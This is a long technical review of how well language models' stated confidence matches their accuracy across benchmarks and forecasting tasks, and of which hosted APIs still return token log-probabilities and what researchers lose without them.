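Weighted by number of questions, these rows average 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both averages are lower than the reported totals, but the gap between them is the same. BoolQ and HaluEval supply about two thirds of the questions. A mix with more reading comprehension and fewer fabricated answers could have made the same models appear underconfident.

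The models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. On the logic puzzles, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and both Gemini models were right at least 95% of the time. The other seven were right only 29% to 45% of the time, with average confidence between 64% and 90%. On HaluEval, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% were right. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave an average confidence of 60%.

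### Why overconfidence grows with difficulty

Psychologists documented the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The table suggests that language models show it too, but the tests differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty. LifeEval varies difficulty while keeping the subject and format the same. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model predicts his age at death and states the probability that the prediction is correct to within five years. Other versions use a margin of 1, 10 or 20 years.

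Life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability. For a person who has reached age *a*, a predicted age *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is

p = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for ages i from k − r to k + r,

where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving from age *a* to age *i*, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at age *i* after reaching it. Both depend on the person's sex.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

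Between the two cases, the true probability rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46. That difference is enough to produce both kinds of error, because confidence starts too high and accuracy then overtakes it. On a straight line through these two results, confidence equals accuracy at about 66%, so the models would be overconfident on questions harder than that and underconfident on easier ones.

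A model can show a hard-easy effect and still be calibrated overall. A model that always writes "80%" and is right 80% of the time is overconfident on the harder half of its questions and underconfident on the easier half. Michael and colleagues favor a similar explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. This weak response is harder to justify on LifeEval, though, because the prompt contains everything that determines how hard the question is.

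Some models did lower their confidence as difficulty rose. The researchers measured the slope of each model's overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence fell as fast as the best achievable accuracy, and a slope of 1 means, roughly, that confidence didn't fall at all. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. The average was 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models.

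### Tests of more recent models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit by Sánchez (2026), found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently. Six hosted models answered 41 financial questions three times each by searching a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but its accuracy was 82.9%. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated on its 97 surest answers (94.5% confidence, 94.8% accuracy), but when its confidence was in the 80s, only 13 of 20 answers were right.

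Adding irrelevant documents made the task harder. Fable 5's expected calibration error, calculated from the published groups, rose from about 0.05 to 0.10, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.16 to 0.19.

These figures are rough because they come from only 41 different questions. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of how they were written, which makes the models look more overconfident than they are. With the irrelevant documents included, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. The share dropped to about 50% when Sánchez provisionally corrected the grading.

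The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a recent model comes from research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega et al., 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The model gave a probability for each and attempted them all. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly posed. On the other 87, the model predicted an average 62% chance of success but resolved only nine (10%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51.

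The predictions were still useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The design probably inflated the stated probabilities, because the model had to fill a list of 100 and could not state a probability below 50%. It also had to predict whether it would succeed, which is different from judging a finished answer.

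Stated confidence was even less informative in *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments. Accuracy rose only weakly and unevenly with confidence, whereas human experts' ratings of each result's predictability tracked accuracy.

A single model can also be well calibrated on one test and poorly calibrated on another. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence tracked its accuracy fairly well on 24 questions with a scale from 1 to 10. On 12 factual questions with a scale from 0 to 100, it wrote "100" eleven times and "95" once, and the grader marked four answers wrong. Both tests are very small, but the second result is consistent with Michael and colleagues' finding that the same model averaged 99% confidence and 85% accuracy on BoolQ. The wording of the prompt also affects the quality of confidence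 estimates.

### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives a calibration error for most of its models. The benchmark, which Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 difficult academic questions. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model checks the answer against the key. The published error is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE:

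RMS calibration error = √[Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)²].

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups. For the 100 answers in the worked example at the start, the RMS error is 0.084 and the ECE is 0.07.

The organizers accepted a question for review only if leading models of the time had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. This selection lowered accuracy by design, so we would expect severe overconfidence from the hard-easy effect. At launch in early 2025, the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

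Calibration errors are much lower now, but so is the error a model would get by claiming certainty every time. That error is 100 minus the model's accuracy, and the last column below shows it. The scores are from Scale's leaderboard on 1 May 2026, as given in Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, except those for GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are from the article's February version.

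| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4% | 80 | 96 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8% | 79 | 92 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 41% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |

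Most of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. Between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and calibration error fell by 11. Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 but no better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model in the table, had a calibration error only three points lower than if it had always claimed certainty, compared with 16 points lower for Nova Pro, the least accurate.

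Accuracy doesn't fully explain calibration error, however. Scale Labs also lists a model with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, and another with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) noted that o3 and o4-mini had significantly lower errors than their predecessors.

General caution may be part of the reason in o3's case. In the study by Michael and colleagues, o3 answered 98% of questions correctly on SciQ and on SAT-EN, but its average stated confidence was only 83% and 76%, respectively. A model that states low confidence everywhere will look well calibrated on a very hard test and poorly calibrated on an easy one, even if it is no better at spotting its own mistakes.

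Wrong answer keys also inflate measured calibration error. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a corrected version of the benchmark, on which Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48% and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the original key had marked wrong.

The available results for the newest models include only accuracy. On HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72% and Gemini 4 Neon 71%. Even if Fable 5.2 claimed certainty on every answer, its calibration error on this set would be only about 20 percentage points. AA-Omniscience covers these model families, but it measures how often they guess instead of declining to answer.

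### Forecasting questions

When a model gives a probability for a future event, it is also stating its confidence, and it cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that happens after its training. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or any other context. On questions resolved after June 2025, four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.1 and 4.6) had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). A forecaster that gave the overall share of "yes" outcomes as its probability for every question would have scored 0.216.

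That baseline is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so in Murphy's decomposition a model's lead over it equals the model's resolution minus its calibration penalty. The Claude models led by only 0.024 to 0.033. Newer versions were no better, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1 (by 0.009). Three of the four models have listed training cutoffs after June 2025, so their training data may even include some of the outcomes.

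Systems that can search for information do much better. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports steady progress, with difficulty-adjusted Brier scores improving from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

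The comparison between AI systems and superforecasters is disputed. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with current systems. Earlier in 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the best AI's Brier score on market questions at 0.059, against 0.039 for superforecasters. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with these questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 entrants had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had reliably beaten it.

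The larger problem for calibration is that these results are for whole systems. Cassi's system, for example, searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models, so a good score doesn't show that any one of those models gives accurate probabilities when a user asks it directly.

### How accuracy distorts comparisons between models

Accuracy affects ordinary calibration scores on any benchmark. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, illustrate this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, then

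ECE = |a − q| and Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q).

If two models state 95% confidence in every answer, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.05 and their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.09. The second model looks far better calibrated, although both state the same confidence. In 40 real comparisons, a larger advantage in accuracy tended to come with a larger advantage in ECE (the correlation between the two gaps was −0.67, which is negative because lower ECE is better).

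Their framework, ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation), recalculates the scores in three ways:

- The instance-aligned view uses only questions that both models got right or both got wrong. It holds the questions and outcomes fixed, and typically keeps 78% of the questions.
- The distribution-aligned view keeps all the answers but reweights those of the more accurate model until both have the same share of right ones. To bring a model from 90% accuracy down to 60%, each right answer counts 0.67 times and each wrong one four times.
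- The candidate-aligned view has both models rate the same pool of answers, which includes answers from each of them.

Yang and colleagues applied ACE to open-weight models on five datasets, using stated confidence, P(True) and sampling consistency. They compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight family), and thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss. In about 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one view reversed the ECE ranking.

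Reversals were less common for any single view. In comparisons between small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the view, the score and the confidence measure. In comparisons between thinking and non-thinking modes, it reached 65% for sampling consistency. For stated confidence, it reached 60% under the distribution-aligned view and 50% under the instance-aligned view.

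A reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong. Suppose model A always states 90% and is right 90% of the time, while model B always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. If we reweight A's answers to an accuracy of 60% but leave its confidence at 90%, its ECE rises to 0.30 and B appears much better calibrated, because the adjustment penalizes A for confidence that was justified.

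Raw ECE is therefore still the right measure for a user who treats a model's stated confidence as the probability that its answer is correct. AUROC is a better measure of how well that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and this kind of reweighting leaves it unchanged.

### Are more capable models better calibrated?

Judging by raw scores, current models are often well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would have scored about 0.19. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation. More reasoning also seemed to help, though not consistently. GPT-5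 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Newer models did not always do better, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, behind older Gemini 2.5 models.

Much of a good Brier score can come from accuracy, as the results for the human volunteer in the same study show. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer only 70.5%. If each had stated their own average accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying their confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040. The volunteer was much better at judging individual answers, which you can't see from the Brier scores alone. However, one person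 is a very small sample.

LifeEval provides the best evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated than chat models for reasons other than accuracy, because all the models scored about the same on it. The reasoning models averaged 54.2% and the chat models 52.8%, both close to the maximum possible 56.8%. But the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

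Memorization explains some of this. Michael and colleagues found strong signs that the model had used figures from the actual life tables in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses. On the responses with no sign of memorization, Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 and GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.084, though their scores were almost identical. Neither accuracy nor memorization easily explains that difference in ECE.

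Still, LifeEval tests whether a model can judge how predictable a stranger's death is. A model can do that from general knowledge of mortality, without any insight into what it does and doesn't know. The claim that more capable models are better calibrated is much weaker on ordinary questions, where such insight would matter. Their stated confidence is often closer to their accuracy, but largely because they are right more often. The calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam show that their confidence can still be far from their accuracy when they are often wrong.

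## Which hosted models return log-probabilities, and what is lost without them?

Outsiders can ask any hosted model to state its confidence, but on hard questions the stated confidence is often far too high. Token probabilities would give them a second measure to compare it with. Providers that offer token probabilities return the log-probability of each token in the answer, usually with those of a few alternative tokens. OpenAI's main models offered this in 2024. GPT-6 Astra does not, Google has withdrawn it from the Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude.

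### Access by provider and model

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists the log-probability access that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave as of September 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return log-probabilities for up to 20 alternatives for each token, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them for up to five in some configurations, and o1 and GPT-5 return none.

GPT-5.2 accepts requests for log-probabilities only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", the default, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*. This setting controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers. At any other setting, the request fails. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reject all such requests.

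OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states the same rule. The rule is more restrictive here because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they cannot return log-probabilities at all. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and the older GPT-6 Sol have the setting. The guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best evidence for DeepSeek is a year old. Toney-Wails and Wails reported in *Certain but not Probable?* (November 2025) that DeepSeek's API returned 20 alternatives per token for a model version from May 2025.

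Evidence about Google's newer models comes partly from its developer forum. In the thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt asked why log-probabilities had disappeared, and the reply was that their absence was intended for all "3.X models". Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 without saying whether it returns log-probabilities.

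| Model | Version from | Log-probabilities | Alternatives per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 | Hsiao |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – | Hsiao |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 | Hsiao |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – | Hsiao, OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Only with reasoning off | 5 | Hsiao, OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | In some configurations | 5 | Hsiao |
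| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | No | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | 2026 | Only with reasoning off | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 | Hsiao |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | No (withdrawn) | – | Hsiao, J_Kvt |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | No | – | J_Kvt |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Google |
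| All Claude models to September 2026 | – | No | – | Hsiao |
| DeepSeek-Chat (R1-0528) | May 2025 | Yes | 20 | Toney-Wails and Wails |

Access matters less for open-weight models such as Mistral Large 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which users can run themselves.

### Withdrawals and conflicting reports

Google officially introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, on 16 July 2025. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) presented them as a way for developers to see why Gemini chose one word over another and to build more reliable applications.

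In practice, access was patchy. A developer in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* reached a daily limit after three requests. Another, in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, described the feature as intermittently available for almost a year as Google changed its interfaces.

Hsiao dates Google's withdrawal to the release of Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. But users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* report getting log-probabilities from the preview versions of both Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until every request suddenly began to fail. Google released the 3.1 Pro preview on 19 February 2026, so the cutoff must have come after that. The reply to J_Kvt that the 3.X models "no longer" return log-probabilities also implies that they once did. Hsiao's table probably describes the situation in September correctly but gives the wrong starting date.

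One user in the same thread also lost access to log-probabilities on Gemini 2.5. That was probably a temporary fault, since J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash months later. But on 18 September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to existing users. Unless Gemini 4 returns log-probabilities, new Gemini API customers may be unable to get them from any current Gemini model.

Reports on GPT-5.4 conflict too. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that requesting log-probabilities for alternative tokens produced an error, and that the service returned only the chosen token's log-probability. But Hsiao ran GPT-5.4 with a scoring method that uses the probabilities of several possible ratings, so alternatives must have been available in at least one configuration. A temporary fault or a difference between OpenAI's interfaces could explain the discrepancy.

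Log-probabilities can also be unavailable when they would be most useful. A developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models returned an empty list of log-probabilities whenever structured outputs were on. Structured outputs force an answer into a fixed format.

### Why providers might withhold them

OpenAI gives no reason for its rule, and the reply on Google's forum gives none either, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

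**Protection against copying.** In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover part of a hosted model from the information its API returned. A language model's last step multiplies a list of perhaps a few thousand internal numbers by a fixed matrix to score every token in a much larger vocabulary, so the scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. Someone who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list and reconstruct the matrix, up to a change of coordinates, but not the rest of the network.

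Log-probabilities also help a competitor train an imitation, because they show how likely the other candidate tokens were at each step, which ordinary text doesn't. Cutting the number of alternatives returned from 20 to five, as OpenAI did between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, would reduce both risks.

Whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities depends more on whether a model is reasoning than on its commercial value, so fear of copying alone does not explain the restriction. GPT-5 nano, one of its cheapest models, rejects requests for log-probabilities, while GPT-5.2, a flagship when it came out, accepts them with reasoning off. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noted that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview.

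A company that keeps a model's reasoning private has a motive to withhold the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens too. It could still return log-probabilities for the visible answer, but they would be hard to interpret without the reasoning that came before it.

The model already computes token probabilities, so the engineering work of returning them is mainly in sending them and supporting the feature in every new interface. A 500-token answer with 20 alternatives per token adds 10,000 numbers. The daily limit on Gemini requests suggests that Google worried about cost, copying or both. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a user reported that Google's newer Interactions API had no fields for log-probabilities.

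OpenAI and Google are also removing other controls over how their models generate text. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI tells developers to drop the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and Google deprecated the setting in July 2026. This suggests that the companies are removing log-probabilities at least partly to simplify their services.

### What researchers and developers lose

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared ways of predicting when a model that chooses where to click on a screenshot would miss. They tested 27 methods on four open-weight models. On GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they could test only the eight that did not need access to log-probabilities, internal activity or attention maps (records of which parts of the input the network draws on).

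Testing methods that can't be run on hosted models on open-weight models instead may not show how well they would work on hosted ones. Kumar and colleagues ran eight methods on both groups, and the methods' rankings on open-weight models were almost uncorrelated with their rankings on hosted models (average correlation 0.08).

Log-probabilities would restore only some of the 19 missing methods. Methods that use internal activity or attention maps need much deeper access to the model, which OpenAI never offered even for GPT-4o.

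Missing log-probabilities also limit comparisons between companies. Hsiao tested 18 models but could compare log-probabilities with stated confidence across generations only in the GPT family. Even there, GPT-4.1 returned 20 alternatives and GPT-5.2 only five, so a change in results between generations may partly reflect the shorter list.

A short list hides some of the model's uncertainty. Toney-Wails and Wails handled this by treating everything outside the list as a single extra token, "other", with whatever probability was left. Suppose the listed tokens have a combined probability of 0.90 and ten unlisted tokens have 0.01 each. The ten tokens contribute

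10 × 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) = 0.66 bits

to the entropy. Treated as one token, they contribute only

0.10 × log₂(1/0.10) = 0.33 bits.

The model therefore looks more certain than it is. When a task allows only a few answers, such as the labels in a classification task, very little may be lost with only five alternatives.

Without log-probabilities, developers lose an inexpensive way to flag doubtful answers. The user who started the thread on GPT-5 had been using them for this in a system that looks up documents before replying. After switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, the user had to remove the feature and asked the forum for another way to measure confidence.

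Without either log-probabilities or control over temperature, users also can't apply the correction that Anthropic's researchers used in 2022, when they raised the temperature to correct overconfidence. Anyone who has the log-probabilities of the options in a multiple-choice question can make this correction afterwards by dividing them by the new temperature and applying softmax again. Without log-probabilities, the closest substitute is to ask the same question many times.

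### Why a token's probability is not the probability of being right

Access to log-probabilities would not be enough to determine whether a model is calibrated, because a token probability measures how likely the model is to write that token, which can differ from the probability of the event it describes. For example, Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die and report only the result. It answered "4" in all ten attempts and gave that token an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die. The probability of rolling a 4 with a fair die is about 0.17.

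The 0.96 is a fair description of what GPT-4.1 tends to write, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the chance of rolling a 4. It doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated about facts, since any number from 1 to 6 is a valid answer, or that it doesn't understand dice, since nobody asked it for the odds.

DeepSeek also answered "4" ten times out of ten, but its average token probability was only about 0.3 with the plain prompt and 0.59 with the fair die. If the service sampled "4" with a probability of 0.3, the chance of ten fours in a row would be below one in a thousand. The researchers' averaging method might explain the mismatch, or the service may sample differently from what its log-probabilities imply. Returned log-probabilities are therefore worth checking against repeated answers before relying on them.

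For questions with a right answer, one difficulty is that several wordings can express the same answer, such as "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin". Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, adds that the prompt can change how probability is split among these wordings. In an invented medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. When the prompt is reworded without changing the patient's details, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case stays at 0.60.

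Even the total of 0.60 is only the probability that the model recommends urgent action. To find out whether 60% of such patients are urgent cases, someone has to check known outcomes.

A further difficulty arises when a model reasons before it answers. The probability that it gives a certain answer is

P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(answer | r),

where r stands for each line of reasoning the model might write. The log-probabilities of the final answer describe only P(answer | r), for the one line of reasoning that the model happened to produce.

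Suppose a model's reasoning on a problem leads to 12 in 60% of attempts and to 15 in the other 40%. In each attempt, the model then writes the number it has just derived with probability 0.99. The log-probability of the final number therefore indicates 99% confidence every time, even though the attempts disagree. Asking the same question repeatedly reveals the disagreement and requires only the text of the answers.

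For a model like GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons, the log-probabilities of the final answer might therefore be of little use. The log-probabilities of the reasoning could show where the model was uncertain, but they are the ones a provider that hides the reasoning has most cause to withhold.

### Evidence that token probabilities can still help

Dixon's study, dated 27 July 2026, provides some of the best evidence that log-probabilities are useful when a model chooses among a few fixed answers. The researcher first decides which phrases count as the same answer and adds up their probabilities, then uses a correction fitted to cases with known answers to turn the totals into estimates of how likely each answer is to be true.

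One experiment compared these phrase probabilities with percentages that the same model wrote when asked. The model read short market commentaries, compiled from data such as share prices and bond yields, and classified each as "Risk-on", "Mixed", "Risk-off" or "Unsure". On 200 commentaries that Dixon held out for testing, classifications based on the phrase probabilities matched the reference label 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the written percentages, a difference of seven percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 13). The phrase probabilities also had a better Brier score, by 0.144.

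The labels came from a manual check against definitions fixed in advance and did not depend on later market movements. The experiment therefore shows that phrase probabilities agreed better with a careful reader of the commentary, but not that they predict events better.

A second experiment used simulated cases in which the exact probabilities of three possible states were known. Dixon fitted the correction on 240 cases and tested it on 100 new ones, separately for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. The corrected estimates came close to the true probabilities for both models. Before the correction, the spread of the model's probabilities was unrelated to the true uncertainty of the case (a correlation of −0.001), so raw log-probabilities would have been useless for deciding which of these cases needed a second look. After the correction, the correlation was 0.74.

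The estimates still depended on the prompt. After paraphrasing, they stayed within a preset margin in 94% of cases for GPT-4.1 mini and all cases for GPT-4o mini. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions, with no change in content, lowered these shares to 71% and 81%. A correction fitted with one prompt may therefore fail with another.

Dixon also derives a limit on the error that missing probabilities can cause. If the recognized phrases cover at least a share m of the model's total probability, and the errors in their grouped probabilities add up to e, then the total error in the final estimates is at most 2e/m. With e at 0.03, the limit is 0.075 when the phrases cover 80% of the probability and 0.30 when they cover 20%. In the simulated cases, the model could answer only with three fixed codes, which had over 99.9999% of the probability, so almost nothing was missing. Free-form answers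 would leave much more of the probability unaccounted for.

These results agree with earlier comparisons on small or older models, in which token probabilities usually separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than stated confidence did. But both of Dixon's models predate GPT-5 and answer without a separate reasoning stage. Hsiao reports the opposite for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where stated confidence predicted human ratings of summaries more consistently than log-probabilities did when the prompt was carefully designed. The advantage of log-probabilities may therefore be shrinking in newer models, but outsiders cannot check this on GPT-6 Astra.

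### Forms of partial access

Providers could help by releasing only the log-probability of each chosen token, without the alternatives, as the GPT-5.4 user received. For Gemma, the average of these over the whole answer was a slightly better guide to errors than stated confidence. Dixon's method would also need the probabilities of phrases that the model didn't choose.

An API could instead let users submit a short list of possible answers and return the probability of each. That would support Dixon's method and P(True), in which a model judges a proposed answer. It would reveal far less about the model than returning 20 alternatives at every step, though someone trying to copy the model could still send many lists. It would not help with essays or other open-ended work.

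Developers can already use a second model to partly make up for missing log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, with its reasoning off, could read an answer from GPT-6 Astra and supply a P(True) for it. This would measure Terra's confidence in the answer, not Astra's, and a weaker model may miss a stronger one's mistakes, so developers would need to test the method on graded answers first.

Providers could also give full log-probabilities to vetted auditors under contract, with limits on how they use the data. This would address most of the worry about copying. Auditors could test whether Dixon's or Hsiao's result holds for the strongest models and compare a model's token probabilities before and after an update. But other researchers could not repeat their work, and the developer who had used log-probabilities to flag doubtful answers still could not do so.

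A confidence score computed by the provider would help that developer most. The provider can use the network's internal activity to compute it, including for models that reason. One number per answer also reveals much less than thousands of log-probabilities. Users could check the score by grading a sample of answers and calculating its calibration error and AUROC, just as they would for stated confidence.

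The provider would have to define what the score is a probability of, particularly for long answers with many claims. A score fitted to one mix of questions may be wrong for another, as with any calibration done before release. The score may also stay high when a model consistently repeats a mistake. If the provider changed the model or the scoring method without notice, a threshold users had chosen on old answers could stop working. Each score would need a version number so that users know when to test it again.

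## How can confidence be estimated from a model's text alone?

Until providers offer a confidence score, users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude have to estimate confidence from the text of the answers alone. They can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If they have some graded answers, they can also train a separate model to predict errors, or correct the confidence figures they already have. These methods require between one call per question and a dozen or more, and each misses some kinds of error.

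### Asking for a number

The method that needs the least compute is to ask the model, in a single call, for an answer and the probability that it is right. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two early Claude models and Llama 2. Stated confidence often had about half the expected calibration error (ECE) of sampling consistency, which they measured by asking each question ten times. They also tried asking for several guesses, each with a probability, because psychologists had found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The table shows GPT-4's ECE on three sets of questions.

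| Method | Trivia | Science | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency, ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

The extra guesses helped a lot on the science questions but made little difference on trivia, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated. Asking for written reasoning first did not improve the calibration of stated confidence.

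*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports less encouraging results. Over eight datasets, GPT-4's stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.18 and an average AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Most of the confidence values the models gave were multiples of five between 80 and 100. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, GPT-4's ECE was only 0.064, but this was because it stated 100% confidence on every question and answered 93.6% of them correctly.

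These models are long out of date, but newer ones still tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence between 0 and 100 on questions about academic subjects, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 wrote "95" on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "100" on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

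Because of this clustering, a user who has time to check only half of Gemini's answers cannot use the stated values to choose among the two thirds marked "100". A bar chart of those values would show the clustering, but an ECE alone might not.

Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile, though. Gemini's accuracy on the answers marked "100" was almost the same as its overall accuracy of 78%. If both figures describe the same pool of answers, its AUROC could not be higher than about 0.57, however well the lower scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. Their averaging over three datasets doesn't obviously explain so large a difference.

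Dai and Wang also varied the scale. They scored each version with a measure from signal detection theory,

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

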